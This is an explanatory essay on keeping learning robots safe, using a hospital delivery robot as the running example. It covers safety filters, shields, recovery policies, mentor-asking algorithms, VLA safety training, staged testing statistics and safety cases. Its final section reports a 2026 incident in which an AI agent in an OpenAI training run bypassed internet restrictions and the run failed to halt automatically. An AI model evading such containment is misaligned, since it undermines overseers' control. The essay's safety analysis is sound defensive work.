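A safety filter checks each command before the robot carries it out, so it can protect people from the first day of training, whatever the policy has learned so far. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a mathematical form of this idea with cars in mind. The designer chooses a function *h* of the robot's situation *x* that is zero or more where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. The filter allows a command only if

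dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* would change under that command, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. *h* is allowed to fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, more slowly as *h* approaches zero, and not at all at zero. Even if *h* always falls as fast as allowed, it shrinks like e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

If the policy outputs a command that breaks this condition, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states that a robot that starts in the safe set is then guaranteed to stay in it. The filter does not depend on how the policy works, and *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that the filter can be added to any controller.

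For the hospital robot, the main danger is driving too fast to stop. If it can brake at 1 m/s², it needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of *v*. With 0.5 metres free in front of it, v²/2 must be no more than 0.5, so it may move at 1 m/s at most. A suitable safety function is the distance left over after braking:

h = D − v²/2, where D is the free distance in metres

Now suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s with one metre free, so *h* is 0.5. The free distance shrinks by *v* each second, and if the robot accelerates at *u*, its stopping distance grows by *vu* each second. With α at 1, the condition becomes

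−1 − u ≥ −0.5, so u ≤ −0.5

If the policy proposes speeding up at 0.3 m/s², the filter makes the robot brake at 0.5 m/s² instead. With α at 2, the robot could keep its speed and brake harder later. Once the free distance is down to 0.5 metres at the same speed, *h* is zero and the robot has to brake fully for any α. A high α saves time, but braking at the last moment may unsettle a patient who sees it.

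The calculation assumes that the robot reacts instantly. If it takes 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, the robot covers another 0.2*v* metres first:

0.2v + v²/2 ≤ 0.5, so v ≤ 0.82 m/s approximately

A small error in the measured distance can cause a collision at a large fraction of the robot's speed. Suppose a robot is moving at 0.82 m/s and its sensor reports 0.5 metres of free space when there are only 0.4. The robot covers 0.16 metres before the brakes respond and has 0.24 metres left to stop in, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s, more than half its original speed. In general, a robot that drives at the limit and overestimates the distance by *e* metres will hit the obstacle at √(2e) metres a second, so even a one-centimetre error leads to an impact at 0.14 m/s. If the sensor is known to be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the filter should subtract 10 centimetres from every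 reading, which in this example lowers the top speed to about 0.72 m/s.

A filter that treats people as stationary obstacles will intervene far too late, because the robot needs about a second to stop from 0.82 m/s, and someone walking towards it at 1 m/s covers about a metre in that time. But if the filter allows for the fastest possible approach from every direction, it may keep the robot at its charging station for most of visiting hours.

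Sometimes no command satisfies every safety rule. Suppose the designer adds a second rule, that the robot must not brake so hard that a porter walking close behind runs into it. If a door opens just ahead, the first rule may require more braking than the second allows. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that a filter can fail in this way when safety limits conflict with what the motors and brakes can do. For simple linear systems, they derive tests that identify in advance the region where a valid command will always exist. A designer who can't run such a test has to decide beforehand which rule the robot should break if the rules conflict.

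A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If a bed blocks the corridor and the policy keeps commanding the robot to drive straight on, the filter will keep stopping the robot, which may stand there until somebody moves the bed. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as filtered robots that move in endless loops or keep drifting further away. These failures can happen even if the controller would always have reached its goal without the filter.

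### Shields for rules that have no distance

Some hospital rules don't involve a quantity that shrinks smoothly, such as a rule that the robot must not enter a lift with a bed in it. For these, designers can use a shield, which is a safety filter for discrete rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically:

1. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until".
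2. The designer also supplies a simplified model of the situations the robot can be in and how each action might change them.
3. A program works out from which situations the robot can be sure of keeping the rules, whatever happens around it.
4. While the robot learns, the shield blocks any action that could take it out of those situations.

The shield has to look ahead because the last chance to prevent an accident may come well before it happens. Suppose a robot must never block a bed, and a service corridor is too narrow for the two to pass. If a bed comes the other way when the robot is halfway along, the robot can't avoid blocking it. The shield therefore has to stop the robot at the entrance whenever a bed could arrive before the robot gets out.

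If the model is right, the robot never breaks the rules, even at the start of training. In the paper's experiments, the shielded programs performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and in most cases learned better, perhaps because they wasted fewer attempts on actions that led nowhere. The main drawback is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

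*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by replacing exact probabilities with ranges. Suppose the hospital accepts a 5 per cent chance per shift that the robot blocks a bed. After watching the service corridor for a few days, it estimates the chance of meeting a bed on each trip at between 1 and 3 per cent. The shield has to use the 3 per cent figure, which allows only one trip per shift, because two would carry a 1 − 0.97² = 5.9 per cent chance of blocking a bed. If further observation narrows the range to between 1 and 1.5 per cent, the shield can allow three trips.

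Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under the worst probabilities in the range, so it doesn't restrict the robot more than the evidence requires. However, the ranges are estimated from samples, so as in PAC learning, there is a small chance that they understate the danger. They will also be out of date if the hospital starts sending more beds through the corridor.

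### A second policy for emergencies

Where nobody can write down the braking distances or the rules, the robot can learn them from examples of accidents. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give the robot a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which takes over near danger. The legged robots that rarely or never fell during practice used a similar arrangement. The method works as follows:

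1. People collect records of the robot breaking the safety rules under controlled conditions, for example by steering it into the nearest obstacle.
2. A network called a safety critic learns from these records to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a violation. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low estimated risk.
3. The task policy proposes an action. If its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold ε, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.
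4. The critic and both policies continue to learn from what happens.

The critic estimates

Q(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here *c* is 1 at a step where a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, and each attempt ends at the first violation. With γ at 1, Q is the probability that a violation will ever happen. A lower γ gives less weight to distant danger, so the recovery policy takes over later. If γ is 0.9, ε is 0.1 and the robot makes ten decisions a second, the recovery policy will take over about 2.2 seconds before a collision that is otherwise certain. If the collision has a 50 per cent chance of happening, that falls to about 1.5 seconds.

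Thananjeyan and colleagues counted violations throughout training in six simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or pulling one block out from among others without toppling any. For comparison, they trained one program without limits and five that relied on penalties or multipliers. One of those five also had a rule that rejected risky actions. For each method, they divided the number of successes during training by the number of violations, after adding one to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method.

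A ratio of successes to violations can be misleading, because 100 successes with 10 violations score almost the same as 1,000 with 100. Here the separate counts support the result. The earlier methods often completed about as many tasks but committed far more violations. On the block task, the best version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations, so the robot didn't have to give up performance for safety. The multiplier and penalty methods were also sensitive to the size of the penalty, while Recovery RL worked over a range of risk thresholds.

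The researchers also tested Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot with delicate and expensive arms. The robot had to bring the tip of an instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles, guided by an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. The researchers ran each method only three times, so this is weaker evidence than the simulations, but it shows that the approach can work from camera images on a real machine.

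The method did much worse without prior training on the recorded accidents, but on the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results, compared with the 20,000 used in the main experiment. A hospital could collect such records by driving the robot into padded dummies, but it would still have to ask whether a dummy moves enough like a patient.

When a system overrules a learning policy, it matters which action the training program records. Suppose the task policy proposes to drive on and the recovery policy brakes. If the program records only the braking, the task policy never learns what follows from its proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore recorded each result under the action the task policy had proposed. Without this change, the robot rarely completed the task.

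Recovery RL has no formal guarantee, because both the critic and the recovery policy can be wrong. In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not get the robot out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could use the critic's warning to call a person.

### Asking a person for help

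A robot that asks someone what to do can learn about a dangerous action without trying it. Cohen and colleagues designed an earlier agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when a robot that asks for help can stay safe while asking less and less often.

At each step, the robot either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, by which Plaut and colleagues mean any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through T steps is the product of these probabilities:

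μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A robot with a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it throughout 10,000 decisions, which is less than 17 minutes of driving. Because a low average risk is not enough, Plaut and colleagues want two quantities to approach zero as the planned period gets longer: the total difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the robot's, and the share of steps on which the robot asks for help.

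This requires the robot to apply what it has heard in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that advice for a similar situation is nearly as good as advice for the present one:

|μ(x, advice for x) − μ(x, advice for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Suppose situations differ only in the width of the free space beside a patient, and L is 0.01 per metre. Using advice from a situation where the space was 10 centimetres wider can then add at most 0.001 to the risk. The robot doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to tell which earlier situations are similar.

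The first result is that, even with local generalisation, a robot that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of its steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in each is independent of the right action in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, one million steps and 1,000 questions. The robot will have no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and will be wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000 (if L is 1), but there are so many wrong guesses that the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below 1 in 10,000.

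The robot can do much better if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn. A mentor who slows down whenever somebody is closer than a certain distance would qualify. The robot also has to know what kinds of rule the mentor might be using. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm that works roughly like this:

1. The robot asks the mentor at random moments and gives less weight to candidate rules that disagree with the answers.
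2. In each new situation, it uses these weights to choose a rule, which proposes an action.
3. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action.
4. If that situation is close enough, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks, follows the answer and remembers it.

The robot makes few mistakes because it learns the rule, and it limits the risk each mistake adds by asking in unfamiliar situations. A robot that will operate for longer uses a stricter definition of "close enough", so the total extra risk can fall even though it has more chances to go wrong.

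In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this to robots that must also do their job well, in surroundings where earlier actions affect later situations. They compare the robot with a mentor who starts from the same place, so if the robot falls down the stairs, its poor performance afterwards still counts against it. The robot's average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. It needs no earlier experience of its surroundings, and nobody has to reset it after a mistake.

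Learning this way takes a very large number of questions. If *n* is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation and *T* is the number of steps, the 2024 bound on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the 2025 bound as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows these values for one million steps, without the constants and logarithms in the full formulas.

| Measurements per situation | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
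|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 questions | 32,000 questions |
| 2 | 251,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
| 10 | 720,000 questions | 534,000 questions |

The hospital robot makes ten decisions a second, so one million steps take about 28 hours. With two measurements, such as the free space and the patient's walking speed, the 2025 bound comes to about one question a second. If the robot asked about whole two-second manoeuvres instead, the same formula would give about 8,200 questions in 28 hours, or one every 12 seconds. That is still far too many for a nurse with other work to do.

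The robot's need for help also falls slowly. With two measurements as input, it would need 64 times as many steps to halve the share of steps on which it asks for help. With ten, it would need about four million times as many. These are worst-case limits, and an ordinary hospital corridor is probably much more predictable. But a camera image contains far more than ten measurements, so the robot would need a compact description of what it sees.

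That description can be wrong. If it represents a patient on crutches in much the same way as a slow porter, the robot will treat the situation as familiar and won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues argue that recognising unfamiliar situations is easier than describing them completely, which seems right, though they accept that recognising them is still difficult. The robot also becomes only about as safe as its mentor. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

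A person also takes time to answer. A delivery robot moving at 0.8 m/s covers 1.6 metres while a nurse thinks for two seconds, so it has to stop safely before it can wait for advice. In practice, a robot that asks for help also needs a safety filter or a recovery policy.

### Limits for robots with large models

These methods are harder to apply to vision-language-action models, because a robot that works from camera images may have no list of distances and speeds to check. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to such a model. They started with SPOC, a household model pretrained on millions of frames of expert behaviour, and trained it further in simulated homes to find, pick up and fetch objects.

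The reward depended only on whether the robot completed the task. The first version of the paper had two separate costs, one for disturbing objects unrelated to the task and one for endangering the robot, for example by hitting walls. At each step, the object cost was 1 if the robot had moved or turned one such object too far, and 2, the maximum, if it had disturbed two or more.

SafeVLA reduced the total cost of violations by an average of 83.58 per cent compared with FLaRe, a method that also uses reinforcement learning but has no safety costs. Task success rose by 3.85 per cent. In extreme failures, where the task was very hard or impossible, the average cost was 2.20 for SafeVLA and 71.68 for FLaRe, according to the project's page for *SafeVLA*. The improvement persisted when the researchers changed the lighting, colours and materials in the simulated homes.

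One of the project's demonstrations shows why harm needs to be measured separately from success. A robot without the safety training had to find a bowl and pick it up. It pushed a cooler across the floor, scattered billiard balls and repeatedly hit a drawer with its arm, but the attempt counted as a success because the robot eventually picked up the bowl.

Researchers disagree about how firm a limit this kind of training provides. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, distinguishes SafeVLA, which builds the constraints into the training objective, from methods that add a penalty afterwards or filter the robot's commands during operation. *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft goal, and that nothing enforces it once the robot is running. The objection is sound for individual actions. A constraint on expected cost is stricter than a fixed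 penalty, but the trained policy can still propose a dangerous movement, and SafeVLA has no separate component to stop it.

*VLSA* adds a safety layer, called AEGIS, to an existing model without retraining it. The layer enforces explicit limits on the robot's commands while the robot operates. According to the paper's summary, it raised the rate of obstacle avoidance by 59.16 per cent and task success by 17.25 per cent. Success may have risen because a robot that hits an obstacle often fails at the task as well. The layer depends on correctly detecting obstacles and estimating their positions.

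*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that multiplier methods often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its alternative, which resembles a recovery policy, uses a safety critic that learns from camera images to estimate from which situations the robot can still avoid harm. Training maximises the reward when the critic rates the robot's situation as safe, and teaches the robot to return to safety when it is near danger. Over five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, this reduced the penalties the robot incurred for violations by 57 per cent on average compared with SafeVLA, and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

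The critic is trained on scores from another model, which rates the safety of images against written criteria. This means people don't have to label every step, but the scores could have blind spots like those Luo and colleagues found in a learned reward.

These results mostly concern finished policies, which could be allowed to do harm during training because it took place in simulation. Zhang and colleagues deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour so that the model could learn to avoid it, which nobody could do on a hospital ward. *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that constrained training without a model of the surroundings tends to involve unsafe exploration. It trains the policy inside a video model, a network that predicts what the camera would see after each action and how much harm would follow. The policy can then make its mistakes in the video model instead of on the real robot, provided that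 the model correctly predicts the accidents that matter.

For a hospital, the choice of costs is at least as important as the choice of algorithm. Zhang and colleagues mention that robots should limit their speed and force around people, but their two costs cover only objects and the robot. The hazards in the later benchmark are corners, blind spots, fragile items, precariously placed objects and dangerous equipment. A robot could therefore do very well on that benchmark without learning to keep its distance from a patient.

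## Testing before a robot works alone

A hospital can't be sure how a robot will behave around patients until the robot has worked around them. Testers deal with this by starting where a mistake does little harm and giving the robot more freedom as the evidence improves. Lin and colleagues predicted in 2008 that armed forces would do the same, giving robot vehicles more autonomy as confidence in them grew. They quoted a US Defense Department roadmap that called for a patient "crawl-walk-run" approach to armed robots. They also expected the robots to keep learning during training missions, which complicates testing because a robot that has learned more since a test may behave differently than it did then.

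### From simulation to the ward

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a machine's damage potential as the harm it could do after it starts to go wrong and before somebody corrects it. This measure helps to put the testing stages in order. Damage potential depends on the task, the surroundings and how quickly people can react. A self-driving car has a lower damage potential on a closed track than in a crowded street. An attentive supervisor lowers it further if the car is moving slowly, but in dense motorway traffic a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger "merely the illusion of control".

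The hospital delivery robot could be tested in stages, with the possible damage increasing at each stage. The figures in this table are examples and don't come from a standard.

| Stage | What the robot does | Evidence for moving on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Drives through virtual wards, with crutches, wet floors and failing sensors | No contact with a person in 3,000 passes of each dangerous kind | Any contact |
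| Closed test area | Passes padded dummies, then volunteers | Real results close to the simulated ones; brakes, safety filter and stop button work every time | A failure that the simulation did not show |
| Supervised work | Makes real deliveries with a person walking behind | Enough hours without harm, counting accidents that the supervisor prevented | Any harm, or any rescue that the robot needed |
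| Limited autonomy | Works alone on one quiet ward at low speed, with ten robots | 30,000 hours without a harmful event | A harmful event or a change in how the ward is used |
| Wider autonomy | Works on more wards, at higher speeds, in larger numbers | Continued monitoring | Too many harmful events, a new building or an untested update |

The hospital should change one condition at a time. If it raises the speed limit and adds a children's ward in the same week, and close passes then become more common, nobody will know which change to reverse.

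Lin and colleagues discuss a military version of limited autonomy: using the first combat robots only in zones of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably left, as a kind of training ground. The equivalent for a hospital robot is a basement corridor at night. However, a year in the basement provides almost no evidence of how the robot will treat someone on crutches, so the count of safe hours has to start again for each new kind of surroundings.

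Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, argues that it is almost impossible to predict what a robot will do in a new setting without experimenting there. In her example, rescuers need a team of robots to map a building after a gas leak and have two designs to choose from. One is slow but has long-range sensors, and the other is fast but has short-range ones. The rescuers have no method for working out beforehand which would do better in that building. She adds that researchers rarely test a robot in many different environments, so results from one place often don't carry over to another. A delivery robot with a good record in one hospital should therefore work under supervision at first when it moves to another.

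### How well simulation predicts real performance

Manufacturers will want simulation to replace as much of the later testing as possible because it is the cheapest stage, but simulated scores can be a poor guide to real performance. For both the robot hands in *UniBYD* (2025) and the starting policy in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment (2026), the real success rate was more than a third lower than the simulated one.

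In Wang and colleagues' trials with the surgical retractor, the simulation got the scores wrong and also failed to rank the policies correctly. A correct ranking could have made it useful despite the wrong scores. The correlation between the simulated and real grasping rates of the five versions is about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The version that did worst in simulation had the second-highest grasping rate on the real arm.

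This was a severe test because the researchers had removed parts that help a policy cope with differences between simulation and reality. Excluding the version that lacked image masking raises the correlation to 0.43, but four or five versions are too few for a firm conclusion either way.

The drawer experiment is more encouraging. Training with the flawed reward model made the robot open the right drawer more often, by about 10 percentage points in simulation and 7 on the real arm. The robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, by about 11 points in simulation and 16 on the real arm. The simulation predicted both increases, though it underestimated the dangerous increase in wrong-drawer openings. Comparing an old and a new policy in simulation can therefore give an early warning even if neither score is accurate.

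Testers can also measure the simulation's error and correct for it. Suppose they run 100 passes in the closed test area and copy each one in simulation. The robot completes 90 of the real passes and 96 of the simulated ones, so the simulated success rate is six percentage points too high. If the robot then completes 98 per cent of 10,000 further simulated passes, the corrected estimate is 92 per cent.

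Matching simulated passes to real ones reduces the number of real trials needed only if the same passes tend to fail in both. With unlimited simulation and the best weighting of the two sets of results, the number needed is 1 − ρ² times the original number, where ρ is the correlation between matched passes. If ρ is 0.9, 19 real trials are as informative as 100 without simulation. If ρ is 0.3, it takes 91. The method also helps little with rare accidents, because 100 matched passes will probably contain none. Simulation is good for comparing policies and rejecting bad ones, but permission to work near patients has to be based on real trials.

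### What supervised work can hide

Supervised work gives the first evidence about real patients, but it understates the risk of the robot working alone because the supervisor prevents some accidents. For example, if the person walking behind the robot prevents nine accidents out of ten, 30,000 supervised hours without harm might show that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 hours under supervision, but only that the robot alone would cause fewer than one in 1,000 hours.

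Testers have to count the accidents that the supervisor prevented. They can't count every intervention as a prevented accident, because many of the corrections in the *Q-OIL* experiment were no better than what the robot would have done. After each intervention, the manufacturer can run a simulation from the recorded situation to see whether the robot would have stopped by itself. If the result is unclear, it is safer to count an accident.

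Close passes are more common than collisions, so they provide evidence sooner. If one close pass in 100 ends in contact, a limit of one contact in 10,000 hours corresponds to one close pass in 100 hours. Testers can check that in about 300 hours. But an update may change that ratio. A robot that has learned to drive faster might make fewer close passes but hit somebody in a larger share of them.

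### Failures that testing misses

Some failures escape even careful testing. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters lost all their on-board computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The engineers obviously knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. All eight failed at once because they ran the same program, and a fleet of robots that shares one policy has the same weakness.

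Testers miss such failures because there are too many combinations of conditions to try. A hospital might have 20 conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a wet floor, a bed in the corridor or a flickering light. These make about a million combinations, and testing each for one minute would take about two years. With 30 conditions, it would take about 2,000 years.

Neural networks can also fail on inputs that a tester won't find by asking what might confuse a person. Scharre cites a study of networks that generally identified objects as well as people do. The networks also identified pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

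A rare failure becomes likely when a machine has enough chances to fail. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the people on board. The Patriots engaged targets only 11 times, so 18 per cent of their engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But the coalition had 60 batteries and flew 41,000 sorties, which gave the Patriots millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, and the failure rate per chance was tiny. A hospital could likewise report a robot's collisions per million passes or per emergency manoeuvre, and should probably report both.

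Testing had revealed one cause of the first accident. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had worked poorly in many training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. The Patriot's computer then misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the operator, whose approval was supposed to be a safeguard, accepted the mistake.

After that accident, crews kept the Patriots on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared at one battery, its operator switched the battery to ready, without knowing or remembering that it was set to fire automatically. The battery launched a missile that hit the F/A-18. A hospital should therefore decide before a trial which results will send a robot back to an earlier stage. It should also test the restricted mode as thoroughly as the normal one, because staff will use it when something has already gone wrong.

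Lin and colleagues doubt that anyone can certify a robot as free of errors, because a test ground differs from a battlefield and the software may contain millions of lines of code. They point out that users keep finding new errors in ordinary programs after release.

### How much failure-free operation proves

Since nobody can test every situation, a hospital has to rely partly on hours of operation without harm. Suppose harmful events happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in *t* hours is

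P(no events) = e^(−λt)

To show that λ is below one in 10,000 hours, the hospital can run the robots for so long that a rate of one in 10,000 would leave only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no event:

e^(−t/10,000) = 0.05, so t = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30,000 hours

If no event occurs, the hospital can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower. If the robots run around the clock, a single robot would need almost three and a half years to log enough hours, and the ten robots in the limited stage would need about 18 weeks. The full fleet of 100 would log 16,800 hours a week and need about 12 and a half days.

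A plan that allows one event takes about 47,400 hours, and one that allows two takes about 63,000. The hospital has to choose the plan in advance. If it starts with the 30,000-hour test and switches to the 47,400-hour test after the first event, the chance that a fleet at the limit will pass rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

A robot that performs better than the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate is one event in 30,000 hours, a third of the limit, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without an event. To have a 95 per cent chance, its rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the limit. This gives manufacturers an incentive to classify doubtful incidents in the robot's favour, so somebody else should classify them.

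One harmful event in 10,000 hours is also a loose limit for a large fleet. At that rate, 100 robots running nonstop would cause about 88 harmful events a year. To show that the whole fleet causes fewer than one a year, the hospital would need three years without a harmful event. Adding robots wouldn't shorten that period, because each robot would have to be safer for the larger fleet to meet the same limit.

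The calculation assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate, that someone notices every one, and that the robots later work in the same conditions as during the test. If the hospital holds one fire drill a year, a fleet that finishes its 30,000 hours in 12 and a half days will probably not encounter one during the test. Time at the charging station shouldn't count toward the total. The policy also has to stay the same throughout the test, which is difficult for a robot that is still learning.

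### Whether an update resets the evidence

If the hospital installs an update every week and each one resets the count, the fleet will never get beyond 16,800 hours. That is enough to show that harmful events are rarer than one in about 5,600 hours, but not that they are rarer than one in 10,000. Robots that learn on the job are even harder to test this way, because their current policy may be only a minute old.

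Restarting testing from zero wastes evidence if the new policy behaves almost exactly like the old one. One way to check is to repeat the old tests on the new version, which is called regression testing. It would have revealed the skills that Zhu and colleagues' robot arms lost. The manufacturer can also run the new policy on the fleet's recordings and compare its commands with the old policy's.

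A recording of the old policy can't show what would happen after the new policy acts differently. If the old policy waited for a patient and the new one moves aside, the recording still shows the patient walking past a stationary robot. Testers have to rebuild that scene in simulation or in the test area. The old tests also cover only situations that somebody thought of or recorded, so an update could pass them all and still introduce a fault in another situation.

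The comparison is still useful because it shows how much of the old evidence survives. Call a pass *changed* if the two policies would act differently in it. If each pass is separate from the next, then

λ_new ≤ λ_old + d × q

Here *d* is the number of changed passes per hour and *q* is the chance that the new policy causes harm in one of them. In the other passes the robot does what it did before, so the old record still applies.

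Suppose the robot makes 20 passes an hour and the update changes one in 1,000, so *d* is 0.02 changed passes an hour. Suppose 60,000 hours without harm have also shown that λ_old is below one per 20,000 hours. The new policy then stays within the limit of one per 10,000 hours if *q* is below one in 400, which 1,200 changed passes without harm would show. The robots would need another 60,000 hours on the wards to encounter 1,200 changed passes, but testers who stage one a minute in the test area can finish in 20 hours.

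Because either finding could be wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90 per cent. Restoring it to 95 per cent takes about 23 per cent more of both kinds of testing. The method also assumes that the staged passes resemble the real ones and that the recordings show how often changed passes will occur.

This suggests limiting how much an update may change the robot's behaviour. Limiting the change in the network's weights is not enough, because a tiny adjustment can switch a close decision from waiting to moving over. Limiting the average change in behaviour is not enough either. Luo and colleagues' explanation of the wrong-drawer failures assumes a penalty on average change, and those failures still nearly tripled.

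Small changes also add up. If each weekly update alters one pass in 1,000, then after a year about 5 per cent of passes could differ from those of the version the hospital tested thoroughly. Testers should compare each update with that version, not just with last week's.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what people believe before seeing the data, and update it as data arrive. For event rates, statisticians often use a gamma distribution as the prior, with two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *k* events in *t* hours, *a* becomes *a* + *k* and *b* becomes *b* + *t*. Starting with *a* at 1 and *b* close to 0 gives the same requirement of 30,000 hours.

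After an update, the manufacturer can multiply the earlier hours and events by a weight *w* between 0 and 1 before adding the new ones. If the fleet has no harmful events, then after *n* weeks it has

effective hours = 16,800 × (1 + w + w² + … + wⁿ⁻¹)

With *w* at 0.5, the total grows from 16,800 to 25,200, 29,400 and then 31,500, so the fleet passes 30,000 in the fourth week. If *w* is below about 0.44, the total never reaches 30,000. The result therefore depends on the value somebody chooses for *w*, and weeks without events can't show which value is right.

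A single weight also describes the danger poorly, because most updates will probably do no harm while an occasional one may introduce a serious fault. Suppose 1 per cent of updates introduce a fault that causes a harmful event every 1,000 hours. After a day without events, or 2,400 hours of fleet operation, the chance that the latest update has such a fault falls from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. If the fault causes an event only every 5,000 hours, the chance is still about 0.6 per cent after a day. Milder faults therefore take much longer to rule out than the worst ones.

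The 1 per cent figure also needs evidence. After a year of weekly updates without a faulty one, the manufacturer could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 5.6 per cent of its updates are faulty. To claim fewer than 1 per cent, it would need 299 updates in a row without a faulty one, which would take nearly six years, and it would have to prepare and check them all in much the same way.

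An update doesn't have to erase earlier evidence that a robot is safe, though the law may still require retesting. The most convincing method is to find the situations where the robot's behaviour has changed and test those directly, because this relies least on guesses about future updates. That is practical for weekly updates, but hardly for a policy that changes every minute. For such a robot, the evidence has to be about the parts that stay fixed, such as the safety filter. Hours of safe operation still count as evidence for the filter while the policy changes, although a new policy may expose the filter to situations that earlier policies avoided.

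### A safety case for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can rely on tests of a robot's policy if that policy is frozen, but a robot that learns on a ward has no final policy to test. A safety case that covers only the finished robot also leaves out the period in which it makes the most mistakes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to the development of the most advanced general-purpose models as well as their deployment, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

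A safety case for training has to show that people are safe even if the policy outputs the worst action available. For a delivery robot learning on a ward at night, the claims might be that the motors can't drive it faster than 0.3 m/s, that the safety filter will stop it before it touches anyone, that a supervisor can halt it within a second, and that no other robot receives the new policy until testers have checked it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and training has to stop if any of them turns out to be false.

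In September 2026, OpenAI had to stop a training run for this reason, though the run involved software agents, not robots. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. An agent got round the restriction. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training of its most capable models. Later that month it proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI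 models safer* notes that full safety cases are a long-term aim of the proposal and that its guidelines don't cover deployment. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By November the company had introduced safety cases and required separate safety reviews before a model could move from research to internal use and before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Most of this information comes from OpenAI itself.

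A similar delay in the hospital would let 100 robots work for a total of 250 more hours after somebody had noticed the problem. The stop should therefore be automatic, and testers should trigger it from time to time to check that it works. They also need to check where the robots stop, because one that stops in front of a fire door creates a new hazard.

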